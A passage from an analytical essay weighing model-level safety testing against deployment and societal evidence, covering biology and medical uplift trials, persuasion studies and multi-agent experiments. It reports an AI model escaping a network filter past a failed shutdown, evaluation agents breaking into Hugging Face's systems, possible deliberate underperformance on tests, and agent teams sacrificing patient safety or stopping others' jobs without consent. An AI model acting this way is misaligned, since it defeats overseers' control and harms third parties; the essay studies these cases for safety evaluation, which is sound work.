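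The model had no customers, so a study of customers could not have revealed this danger. The incident therefore supports examining models before release, but it gives less support to examining them in isolation from their deployment context, which here was OpenAI's own research environment. The model's behavior led to an escape only because the filter had a gap, and the escape lasted as long as it did because the shutdown failed. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. In Leveson's terms, nothing enforced that constraint once the model found the gap, and a test of the model alone would not have found the faulty filter.

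Tests of ability can still help a company decide how tightly to contain a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires protections during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company extended its monitoring requirement to all use of the model Astra with tools in August 2026, after early evidence that Astra might be at that level. The requirement previously covered only evaluations and reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and called for structured safety documentation before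 any developer continued reinforcement learning on a frontier model.

Testing can itself cause harm. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems were undergoing internal cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the company had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure the full risk, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Shevlane and colleagues had warned that a badly managed test of whether a model can spread itself might let it do so. Evaluators face an awkward choice because the tests that best reveal a dangerous ability often give the model the most freedom to use it.

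### Abilities that testers miss

The rule-out argument depends on showing that a model lacks an ability, but a failed test does not quite show that, because the testers may have prompted the model in the wrong way. OpenAI's GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers discovered that they could make it perform much better, without changing the model, by prompting it to work through a problem in steps. Anyone who had used earlier prompts to conclude that it lacked an ability could have been wrong. Shevlane and colleagues treat such hidden abilities as a basic limit on what evaluations can establish.

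The AI Security Institute's cybersecurity and AI specialists probe models at length. This expert probing gives a more reliable upper limit than quick automated tests, but the limit still depends on the team's skill. McDermid and colleagues similarly doubt that a safety case based on a model's inability to cause harm can be very strong while nobody fully understands how a model with millions or billions of weights works.

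Even a well-designed test leaves some uncertainty because the number of attempts is limited. Suppose a model fails all of 100 independent tasks that are typical of what an attacker needs. Its true success rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, an attacker who tried 50 times would have almost a four in five chance of succeeding at least once. This matters a great deal in hacking, where a program can check immediately whether an attack worked, but less in biology, where each attempt may take weeks of laboratory work and a failure may be hard to explain.

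Evaluators can show more convincingly that a model lacks a dangerous ability by including easier tasks. Shevlane and colleagues recommend a wide range of difficulty so that researchers can see an ability approaching the danger threshold. A model that fails even the simple steps of an attack is unlikely to complete it with better prompting, but one that fails only the hardest step might need only a small improvement in method. Shevlane and colleagues also want researchers to study a model's internal workings as well as its answers, partly because a model may deliberately underperform.

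A rule-out can also go out of date. After release, someone may connect the model to new tools or combine it with a newer model that supplies the capabilities it lacked. The problem is worst for published weights, because nobody can recall them. The result of the pre-release test has to remain valid for as long as people use copies, and those people have years to improve on the testers' methods. So a rule-out is hardest to defend for the models where a developer most needs one. Shevlane and colleagues call evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and they warn that too much trust in good results could lead companies to release risky models.

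### Harm without a dangerous ability

Some harms do not require any ability that an evaluator would consider dangerous. One is overreliance, when people trust an AI system more than its accuracy justifies. A nurse might accept a wrong dose from a chatbot because its answers are usually right. The only abilities involved are writing clearly and answering medical questions, and the hospital wanted the chatbot for both. A developer cannot rule out the harm by showing that the model lacks these abilities, because the model would be useless without them.

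Shevlane and colleagues limited their argument to misuse and misalignment on an extreme scale. They left out harm from models that do important tasks badly, which they thought existing tests of accuracy would address. They also left out "structural" risks, which depend heavily on how AI interacts with society, the economy and politics. They expected model evaluation to reveal less about these risks. Their argument is much weaker as a defense of judging all AI risk from the model.

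Accuracy tests alone can't measure the harm from overreliance either, because that harm depends on both how often the model is wrong and how often users fail to notice. To take invented figures again, suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers in every 1,000 and its users, who have learned to be careful, miss 20 percent of them, leaving 20 errors uncaught. A better model gives only 40 wrong answers in every 1,000, but its users have stopped checking and miss 80 percent, leaving 32. The more accurate model therefore causes more harm. Researchers have to watch people use a model to find out how many errors they miss.

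## Do test scores predict what people can do with a model?

Until recently, few researchers had observed people using a model on safety-related tasks, but several large trials have now appeared. They address whether a model's test score shows what people can do with it, the first factual question on which the critics and the testers disagree.

If people get less help from a model than you would expect from its test score, the score overstates both how safe the model is as a medical chatbot and how dangerous it is as a source of help with weapons.

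### How researchers measure uplift

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a position paper by Michelle Vaccaro and three colleagues at MIT, recommends that every uplift study compare at least three conditions. In one, people do a task with search engines and other ordinary tools. In another, the model does the same task alone. In the last, people do it with the model, using the interface they would have in real life. If H, AI and HAI stand for average performance in these conditions, two ratios summarize the result:

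U = HAI / H

S = HAI / max(H, AI)

U, the uplift ratio, compares people using the model with people working alone, and a value above 1 means that the model helped. S, the synergy ratio, compares people using the model with whichever did better alone, the people or the model. Suppose people alone solve 10 problems out of 100, the model alone solves 60, and people with the model solve 40. U is 4, so the model helped them. S is only 0.67, so they would have done better to hand in the model's answers unchanged. Most tests before release measure only AI, the model's score when it works alone, and neither ratio can be calculated from that score.

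The uplift ratio U has no finite value when nobody succeeds without the model, because H is then zero. Vaccaro and her co-authors treat an infinite U as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the closest scrutiny. That is sensible if the task is impossible without the model, but a trial shows only what happened in one sample. If 2 percent of unaided people could do a task, a group of 76 would still contain no successes about one time in five. A single success in the group using the model would then make U infinite, even if the model hadn't helped.

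The ratio also doesn't show the absolute size of the change. A rise from 0.1 to 0.5 percent and a rise from 20 to 100 percent both give a U of 5, so researchers should report the difference HAI − H as well.

Vaccaro and her co-authors also want researchers to reverse the usual statistical priorities, since missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend samples large enough to give a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a U of 5. A finding of "no significant difference" should not be reassuring by itself, because trials that are too small usually produce that result.

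Earlier studies fell well short of this. The think tank RAND compared 15 teams planning biological attacks and found a U of 0.94, while OpenAI tested 100 people on related research tasks and found 1.15. Neither result was statistically significant. Anthropic reported a significant U of 2.1 in its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a non-significant 1.5 for the same model in a later trial. Because results for the same model can vary this much, small differences between models mean little.

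### Chatbots and medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a trial with all three conditions. They gave each of 1,298 people in the United Kingdom one or two of ten scenarios written by doctors and asked them to imagine falling ill as described. The illnesses ranged from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Participants had to name the medical conditions they thought relevant and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a large language model (LLM): GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

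The models alone, given the full text of a scenario, named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, which puts S below 0.37. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots, so U was below 1.

The scoring may exaggerate this gap. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list. This favors longer lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The comparison of courses of action is fairer because everyone had to choose exactly one. The models alone chose correctly 56.3 percent of the time and people using them less than 44.2 percent, a much smaller gap. But the people using them still chose no better than the control group.

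Bean and colleagues used the transcripts to find out where accuracy was lost. A relevant condition came up in 66 to 73 percent of conversations, depending on the model, compared with over 90 percent when the models read the whole scenario. Users often left out important details. In 16 of the 30 conversations they studied closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information.

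Users then had trouble recognizing the right suggestion. In roughly a third or more of conversations, the model's replies included a relevant condition but the user's final answer did not. The replies contained about two suggested conditions per conversation, and only 34 percent of these were relevant, so users had to choose among them without medical knowledge. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding on the brain in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

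Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions, and the scores were largely unrelated to how well people did. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the exam questions while its users scored below 20 percent. The team then replaced the participants with a language model playing a patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their results varied much less. Their success at naming conditions was unrelated to that of the human participants.

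*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes estimating each new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, with human trials only as spot checks. Bean and colleagues' results count against this proposal, because they show that exam scores do not predict which illnesses users will struggle with. But the study compared ten scenarios and only three models, all of which did well on their own, so it is weaker evidence on whether people would get more help from a much more capable model.

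### What has changed since 2024

The Oxford team collected its data between August and October 2024, and the models it tested are now far behind the best. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, the researchers reply that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites some supporting evidence, an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for medical questions, directed more than half of emergencies to care within 24 to 48 hours instead of to an emergency department.

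But *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly repeated a triage test on newer models such as GPT-5.2 and found that question format affected how often the models appeared to fail. Without human participants, it is hard to tell which format is closest to real use.

Nobody appears to have published a direct repeat of the Oxford trial with current models. A similar Chinese trial, registered as *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. According to Veeva's listing, the trial compared people using DeepSeek with people using a search engine. Its results do not seem to be public yet.

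A much larger Google study suggests that better product design can recover some of the accuracy lost when people use a model. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a symptom-checking chatbot. In one version, users led the conversation and decided what to mention. In the other four, the chatbot asked follow-up questions, and these versions were on average 27.6 percent more accurate.

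The versions differed in their instructions, so a test of the model alone could not have predicted the difference in results. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of possible diagnoses, not what users decided to do. Their study therefore covers only the information that users fail to give, and does not show whether users would pick the right condition from the list.

Medical training also seems to help. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 participants, students with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without one, a U of 2.4. The students knew enough to describe a case properly and judge the answer, which members of the public in the Oxford trial found difficult.

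### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of uplift in a physical laboratory. The research organization Active Site ran the trial with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

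Seventy-six participants could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that might have blocked their requests. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and they had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

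The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). That makes U 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The interval is so wide because very few participants finished. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8 percent would succeed without models and 40.4 percent with them. A separate panel of subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12 percent without models and 27 percent with them. At the actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

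Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance. Both results suggest that a fivefold uplift was unlikely with the models of mid-2025, but leave open whether those models doubled a novice's chances.

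The models also appeared to help modestly. On a task that involved keeping cells alive, 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of these steps, a larger share of people with models than without reached the step. Some of those with models might have finished if they had had more time. However, everyone had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would first have to set up.

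The models were weakest where participants needed exact details. They often recommended the wrong materials for one of the core tasks, so although people with models submitted their first requests sooner, their requests were correct no more often than the other group's. Those who used the models most did no better on the cell task than those who used them least. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument.

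As the weeks passed, people who had the models became less convinced that the models helped, while people without them became more convinced that they would have helped.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a very different result the same month. The researchers, mostly from the data company Scale AI and from SecureBio, gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer. Ten people without a science degree answered written questions, sometimes with language models and sometimes without. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, worked on longer problems, usually one each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding problem.

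The summary of the paper states that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those without. This figure is an odds ratio, as the results section makes clear when it gives the interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so an odds ratio is not the same as a ratio of accuracies. Zhang and colleagues estimate that access to models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent:

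odds ratio ≈ (17/83) / (5/95) ≈ 3.9

accuracy ratio ≈ 17/5 = 3.4

The first result matches the published 4.16 apart from rounding. U, as defined earlier, was about 3.4. If accuracy had risen 4.16 times, it would have reached about 21 percent. The gap between an odds ratio and a ratio of success rates is larger when success is common. The trial with medical students reported an odds ratio of 7.0, although the students with a model were only 2.4 times as likely to be right.

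An accuracy ratio of 3.4 is still large. On a test of virology troubleshooting, the average score rose from 5.1 to 27.7 percent. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. That comparison favored the novices, who had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had 15 to 30. Safeguards made little difference, since 89.6 percent of the novices with models gave no sign of difficulty getting around them.

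The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On a test of molecular biology, the best model alone scored 49.2 percent and novices with models scored 25.3 percent, an S of about 0.5. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, novices with models scored 27.8 percent and the best model alone scored 21.1 percent. A model's own score is therefore not always an upper limit on what people can do with it. This is a problem for the rule-out argument, because a model that fails a task alone might still supply what a person lacks. The exam result is weak evidence for this, since a few participants had found some of the questions online.

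### Why the results differ

Both biology studies used models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better models cannot explain the contrast between their results. The table compares success rates or average scores with and without models.

| Study | Task | Without models | With models | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | All three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |
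| Hong and colleagues | Keeping cells alive | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | All computer-based problems | about 5% | over 17% | about 3.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Virology troubleshooting questions | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Long virology problem, key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.92 |

Much of the contrast probably comes from what participants had to produce. In question-answering tasks, as in persuasion experiments, the model's output can be the finished product. About 80 percent of the novices in Zhang's study reported getting direct answers to key questions. In a laboratory, someone still has to carry out the advice by hand and notice when something has gone wrong.

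Laboratory work also involves a series of steps, and failing one can spoil the result. Suppose three tasks have success rates of 60, 30 and 30 percent, so that about 5.4 percent of people complete all of them. If a model raises only the first rate, to 75 percent, the share who complete all three rises to about 6.8 percent. In a group of 76, that is about one extra person, a difference too small for a trial of this size to distinguish from luck. Zhang and colleagues scored most of their questions separately, so an improvement on any of those raised the average.

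Uplift also depends on what people already have. For the long virology problem, Zhang and colleagues gave participants the published paper describing the method they needed, and the models' advantage disappeared. The researchers think this is because participants no longer had to search for the method. The result is uncertain because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, but it fits the idea of marginal risk.

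Skill with language models may have mattered too. Some of Zhang's participants had experience testing models or writing prompts, while Active Site gave everyone four hours of general training. Novices in Zhang's study did better when they deferred more to the models. Deferring would have been harder in the Oxford trial, because the models usually offered several conditions and most were wrong.

Test scores thus predicted uplift fairly well when the task resembled the test, but poorly when people had to decide what to tell the model, choose between its suggestions or work with their hands. This supports the critics' demand for trials with people. It does not undermine using tests to rule out harms, because none of these trials found a large benefit from models that lacked the relevant ability.

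### Novices or experts

By mid-2026, researchers and companies had published at least eleven trials that compared people with and without language models on biological tasks. Only two, Active Site's and a pilot from Los Alamos National Laboratory, took place in a laboratory, and both tested novices. In the Los Alamos pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025), ten novices tried to get bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. Those with a model seemed to do somewhat better, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant.

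Some biosecurity researchers object that these trials test the wrong people. A novice needs enormous help to become dangerous, while a trained biologist may need only a little. If so, models will enable experts to cause a catastrophe before novices can, and trials with novices will give a late warning. Experts can also ask more precise questions and are more likely to notice a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, benchmark questions in technical language may be a poor guide to how much a model helps a beginner.

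The few studies of experts somewhat support this view. In a 2024 trial by OpenAI, biologists with doctorates who had access to GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a trial in which 33 biologists at doctoral level wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with a model averaged 0.64 and those without one averaged 0.37. The difference was significant, with a U of 1.7, but no plan was fully workable.

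A model's mistakes can mislead even experts. In a small study by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, trained biologists had to predict the consequences of an organism they did not know well. Those with a language model did slightly worse than those without one, partly because its invented claims misled them.

The case for testing novices is that there are many of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 novices want to carry out an attack and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, while ten experts each have a 1 in 100 chance. If a model triples the novices' chances, it adds 0.02 expected successful attacks. If it raises the experts' chances by half, it adds 0.05. The experts have the lower uplift ratio but account for more of the added attacks. With 5,000 novices, the novices would account for more.

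Nobody knows the real numbers, so evaluators have good reason to test both beginners and people with some training. The most obvious missing test is a laboratory trial with people who have some training, such as biology students. It would cost more than a trial with beginners, because experienced people are harder to recruit. It would also show whether the gains in Active Site's trial were small because of the limits of the models or of the people using them.

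### The same answer for different people

Most safety tests will continue to rely on graders who read a model's answers, since trials with people take months. But these graders can better account for who is asking. *Safe for Whom?* (December 2025) had evaluators score the same chatbot advice on health and money with and without knowledge of the user's circumstances. Evaluators who knew nothing about the user rated the answers safer. For the most vulnerable users, the average safety score fell from about 5 to about 3 on a seven-point scale when evaluators knew their circumstances.

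A plan for eating much less may be reasonable advice for one person and dangerous for someone recovering from an eating disorder, and a grader who sees only the question cannot tell which of them asked it. The researchers made the questions more realistic by adding the details that users said they would disclose, but the scores did not improve significantly.

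## Harms that appear over time, among AI systems or across society

Even a trial with real users covers a limited number of people, each using one AI system for a limited time. Critics of model-level testing argue that such trials would also miss some harms, because these build up over months, arise when AI systems interact, or spread through a whole society. Testing a single model cannot reveal these harms directly, and people disagree about whether they exist on a scale that matters and whether anyone can measure them.

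### Persuasion over weeks and months

AI persuasion is a useful case because researchers have measured it both in single conversations and over a longer period. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers the single-conversation experiments and analyzes 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Several of the researchers work at the AI Security Institute, which has teams studying AI's influence on people and society. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI system.

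AI shifted people's views 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, they gave about 21 pence more after talking to AI and 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser.

Most of this had worn off when the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the policy conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first. In an earlier study led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025),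 between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If the effect kept shrinking by about 60 percent a month, almost none would be left after ten months, so it probably drops quickly and then levels off, although the two studies used different models.

A small lasting effect would matter more if repeated conversations added to it, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave that question open. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came closer to answering it in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

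Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

The difference is easier to interpret with a distinction that Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, take from political science. To be persuaded, people have to receive an argument and then accept it. In simplified form:

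average shift = r × a

Here r is the share of people who receive the argument and a is the average change among those who do. An experiment that assigns everyone to a persuasive conversation sets r close to 1. In the covert condition, r depended on how often people happened to discuss the policy. If a had still been 21 points, an average shift of 1 point would mean that only about 5 percent of people received the argument. The covert arguments may also have been less convincing, and the average shift alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

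Political campaigns also struggle to get people to engage with chatbots. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7 percent of whom replied. Even if each voter who replied had shifted by 12.9 points, the average shift among everyone the campaign texted would have been about 0.2 points. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, similarly argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. But Simon also cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, so they might still be worth using.

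The eight-week experiment supports the critics' methods more than their fears. Only a long study of ordinary use could have shown how much smaller the effect is when nobody has arranged a debate, but the study found little accumulated harm. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that the usual survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. For anyone deciding whether to release a model, overstating the danger is safer than understating it.

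Hackenburg's experiments partly support the testers, because a short test was enough to find an ability greater than that of human experts. They also show that the ability depends partly on the product. When the researchers made the AI write messages of about 55 words and wait about a minute and a half before replying, as the debaters had, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. A company could set such limits without changing the model, though its customers would probably dislike them.

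Neither study covers people who willingly return to the same chatbot for years and come to trust it, as users of companion chatbots may. A company or government that controlled such a chatbot would not have to compete for their attention. Eight weeks of occasional argument about one policy is weak evidence about that situation.

### Groups of AI agents

AI agents, systems that take actions such as running code or booking appointments, increasingly work in groups. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows why a test of one agent may not predict what a group will do. Groups of nine agents tried to complete eight jobs, and each agent had to choose where to send a request. All nine agents in a group saw the same number in their instructions in one condition, while each saw a different number in the other. Across all the groups, the researchers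 used the same set of instructions in both conditions and changed only which agents were grouped together.

With OpenAI's Sol model, agents sent 160 of 216 requests to the option labeled A when group members shared a number, and 158 when their numbers differed. Yet none of the 24 groups with shared numbers completed all eight jobs, while nine of the 24 groups with different numbers did. With Google's Gemini, one group with shared numbers and thirteen with different numbers completed all eight. Agents that see the same number probably tend to make the same choice and crowd one another out, while different numbers spread them across the options. Recording only how often agents chose A would have shown almost no difference between the conditions.

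That experiment measured efficiency. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked at safety, comparing a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers that all ran on the same model. One task was to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were instructed to write a program that caught at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

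No program could meet both the safety goal and the budget. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the safety goal meant treating at least 27 people. That alone would bring the average cost to $1,445. A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 people and would miss at least half of the cases. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

Teams generally sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, agents built a program to recommend news articles, with the safety goal of keeping out misinformation. There, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps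 of 12 to 17 points. Neither a model's behavior on its own nor its behavior in a different team task reliably predicted how a team would behave.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, and try to fix it. Single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams, averaged across the models. Accounting for these three behaviors reduced the difference to 4 points, which was no longer statistically significant. The explanation worked less well for the news task, where the behaviors consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

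It is often good for an agent to stay within its assigned task, since a developer would not want it to rewrite a colleague's work whenever it disagreed. A test of a single agent might well reward this restraint, but in a team it can leave no agent checking the whole program. Group chats and peer review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone.

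The agents on those teams all shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different person but had to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone, across 77 scenarios in four environments. The table gives results for two Claude models in three of the environments when team members could message one another.

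| Shared resource | Measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code | Share of best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

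In the remaining environment, agents placed group food orders or booked trips together. One user in each group had a particular request, sometimes for a safety reason such as the timing of medication. The coordinator honored these requests about twice as often as the teams did.

The causes varied. In the computing task, many agents in large groups did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in groups of four to 10 percent in groups of sixteen. Agents running some other models instead repeatedly stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent. In the group orders, agents often checked out before reading messages that colleagues had already sent. With Opus 5, 73 percent of previously failed runs succeeded when a software rule blocked checkout until an agent had read its messages, compared with 46 percent when the researchers reran them without the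 rule.

These results strongly support the critics' point that good conduct by a single agent doesn't guarantee good conduct by a group. They are weaker evidence that such harms can't be tested for, because both teams found the problems in a laboratory, without human users, and a developer could run similar experiments before release. In DeepMind's framework, such experiments would mostly count as evaluations of an AI system in isolation, not of its systemic impact.

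Group experiments are also artificial in much the same way as the tests the critics object to. Srinivasan and colleagues chose software tasks in which earlier research had found a gap and deliberately gave the agents conflicting goals, so their results cannot show how often teams behave worse in ordinary work. The coordinator in *Worse Together* received every user's request directly, an advantage few real systems would have when the users are strangers or competitors. Both studies relied partly on language models to judge the agents' behavior. The remedies also varied so much between tasks that a company could not assume a fix from one experiment would work in its own product.

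Choosing which groups to test is also difficult. Ten models can form 48,620 different teams of nine if a model can appear more than once, before counting different roles, tools and instructions. Running 74 of the *Worse Together* scenarios once, with every team member using the same model, meant processing about 3.4 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. Agents from different companies may also meet in settings that nobody designed, and Paliskara and colleagues point out that nobody there may have the authority to appoint a team leader.

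### Harm along a supply chain

Several companies often contribute to one AI product, and its parts include databases, filters and instructions as well as models. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses "cascade" for how each part affects what the next part receives, so that the effects accumulate.

Their example is a mental-health chatbot that a company provides for its staff. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the combined messages as a mental-health crisis. A language model then writes a reply suited to a crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report about someone who was briefly stressed.

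A good model could contribute to a bad result, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 messages come from people in a real crisis, and the outside service correctly classifies 95 percent of crisis messages and 95 percent of all others. It will identify 95 of the real crises and raise 495 false alarms. The language model might reply very well to people in crisis and score well on a test of that skill, but about five in six of its crisis replies would go to people who did not need them.

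Testing the whole chatbot could reveal the false alarms, but Neumann and Singh object that it might not reveal which part caused them. The employer may not know how the outside service makes its decisions, and the service's owner may not know that the employer files a report after each alarm. Neumann and Singh want auditors to trace effects from one part to the next and establish who controls each part, in addition to testing models.

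The argument resembles Leveson's account of the chemical plant accident, in which every part worked as specified. That accident really happened, whereas the chatbot example is hypothetical. The example shows how a harm could arise that a test of the language model would miss, but not how common such harms are.

### Young workers and the attribution problem

Harm to a whole society is harder to trace than harm in a single product. To blame an AI system for a change in society, researchers have to work out what would have happened without the system. Recent research on employment among young people shows how difficult this attribution problem can be.

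In August 2026, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. They did not find widespread job losses. The Banque de France reported in October that French companies' hiring of young people into permanent jobs had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total employment. A Statistics Canada study, covered by Head Topics in November, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Hiring of young people in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

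These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies measured different things. Suppose a company employs 100 people, and 20 leave and 20 join each year. If only 14 leave the next year and the company hires 14 to replace them, hiring has fallen by 30 percent and people looking for a first job have fewer openings, but a count of employees would still show 100.

Researchers often try to isolate AI's effect by comparing occupations:

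estimated effect = change in exposed jobs − change in other jobs

If hiring of young people fell by 15 percent in exposed jobs and 9 percent in other jobs, the estimated effect of AI would be a fall of 6 percentage points. This assumes that, without AI, hiring would have changed equally in both groups, which is doubtful for this period. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the same year that central banks sharply raised interest rates and technology companies began to cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Software jobs are among the most exposed to AI, so the estimate could include some of the effects of higher interest rates.

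AI can also affect the jobs used for comparison. If a graduate who cannot find work as a programmer takes a job in a shop, employment falls in an exposed occupation and rises in a comparison occupation. The gap between the two then overstates the total number of jobs lost.

Even a reliable estimate of AI's total effect would not identify the model responsible. An employer may use models from several companies, or may stop hiring before any model has done any of the work, because its managers expect AI to improve. A regulator therefore could not use the estimate to decide whether a particular model should have been released.

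The critics are right that a test of a single model cannot show what happens to young workers, because that depends on how employers respond. But economists with national data have not settled the question either, nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, so measuring at the level of society does not guarantee an answer.

### Collingridge's dilemma

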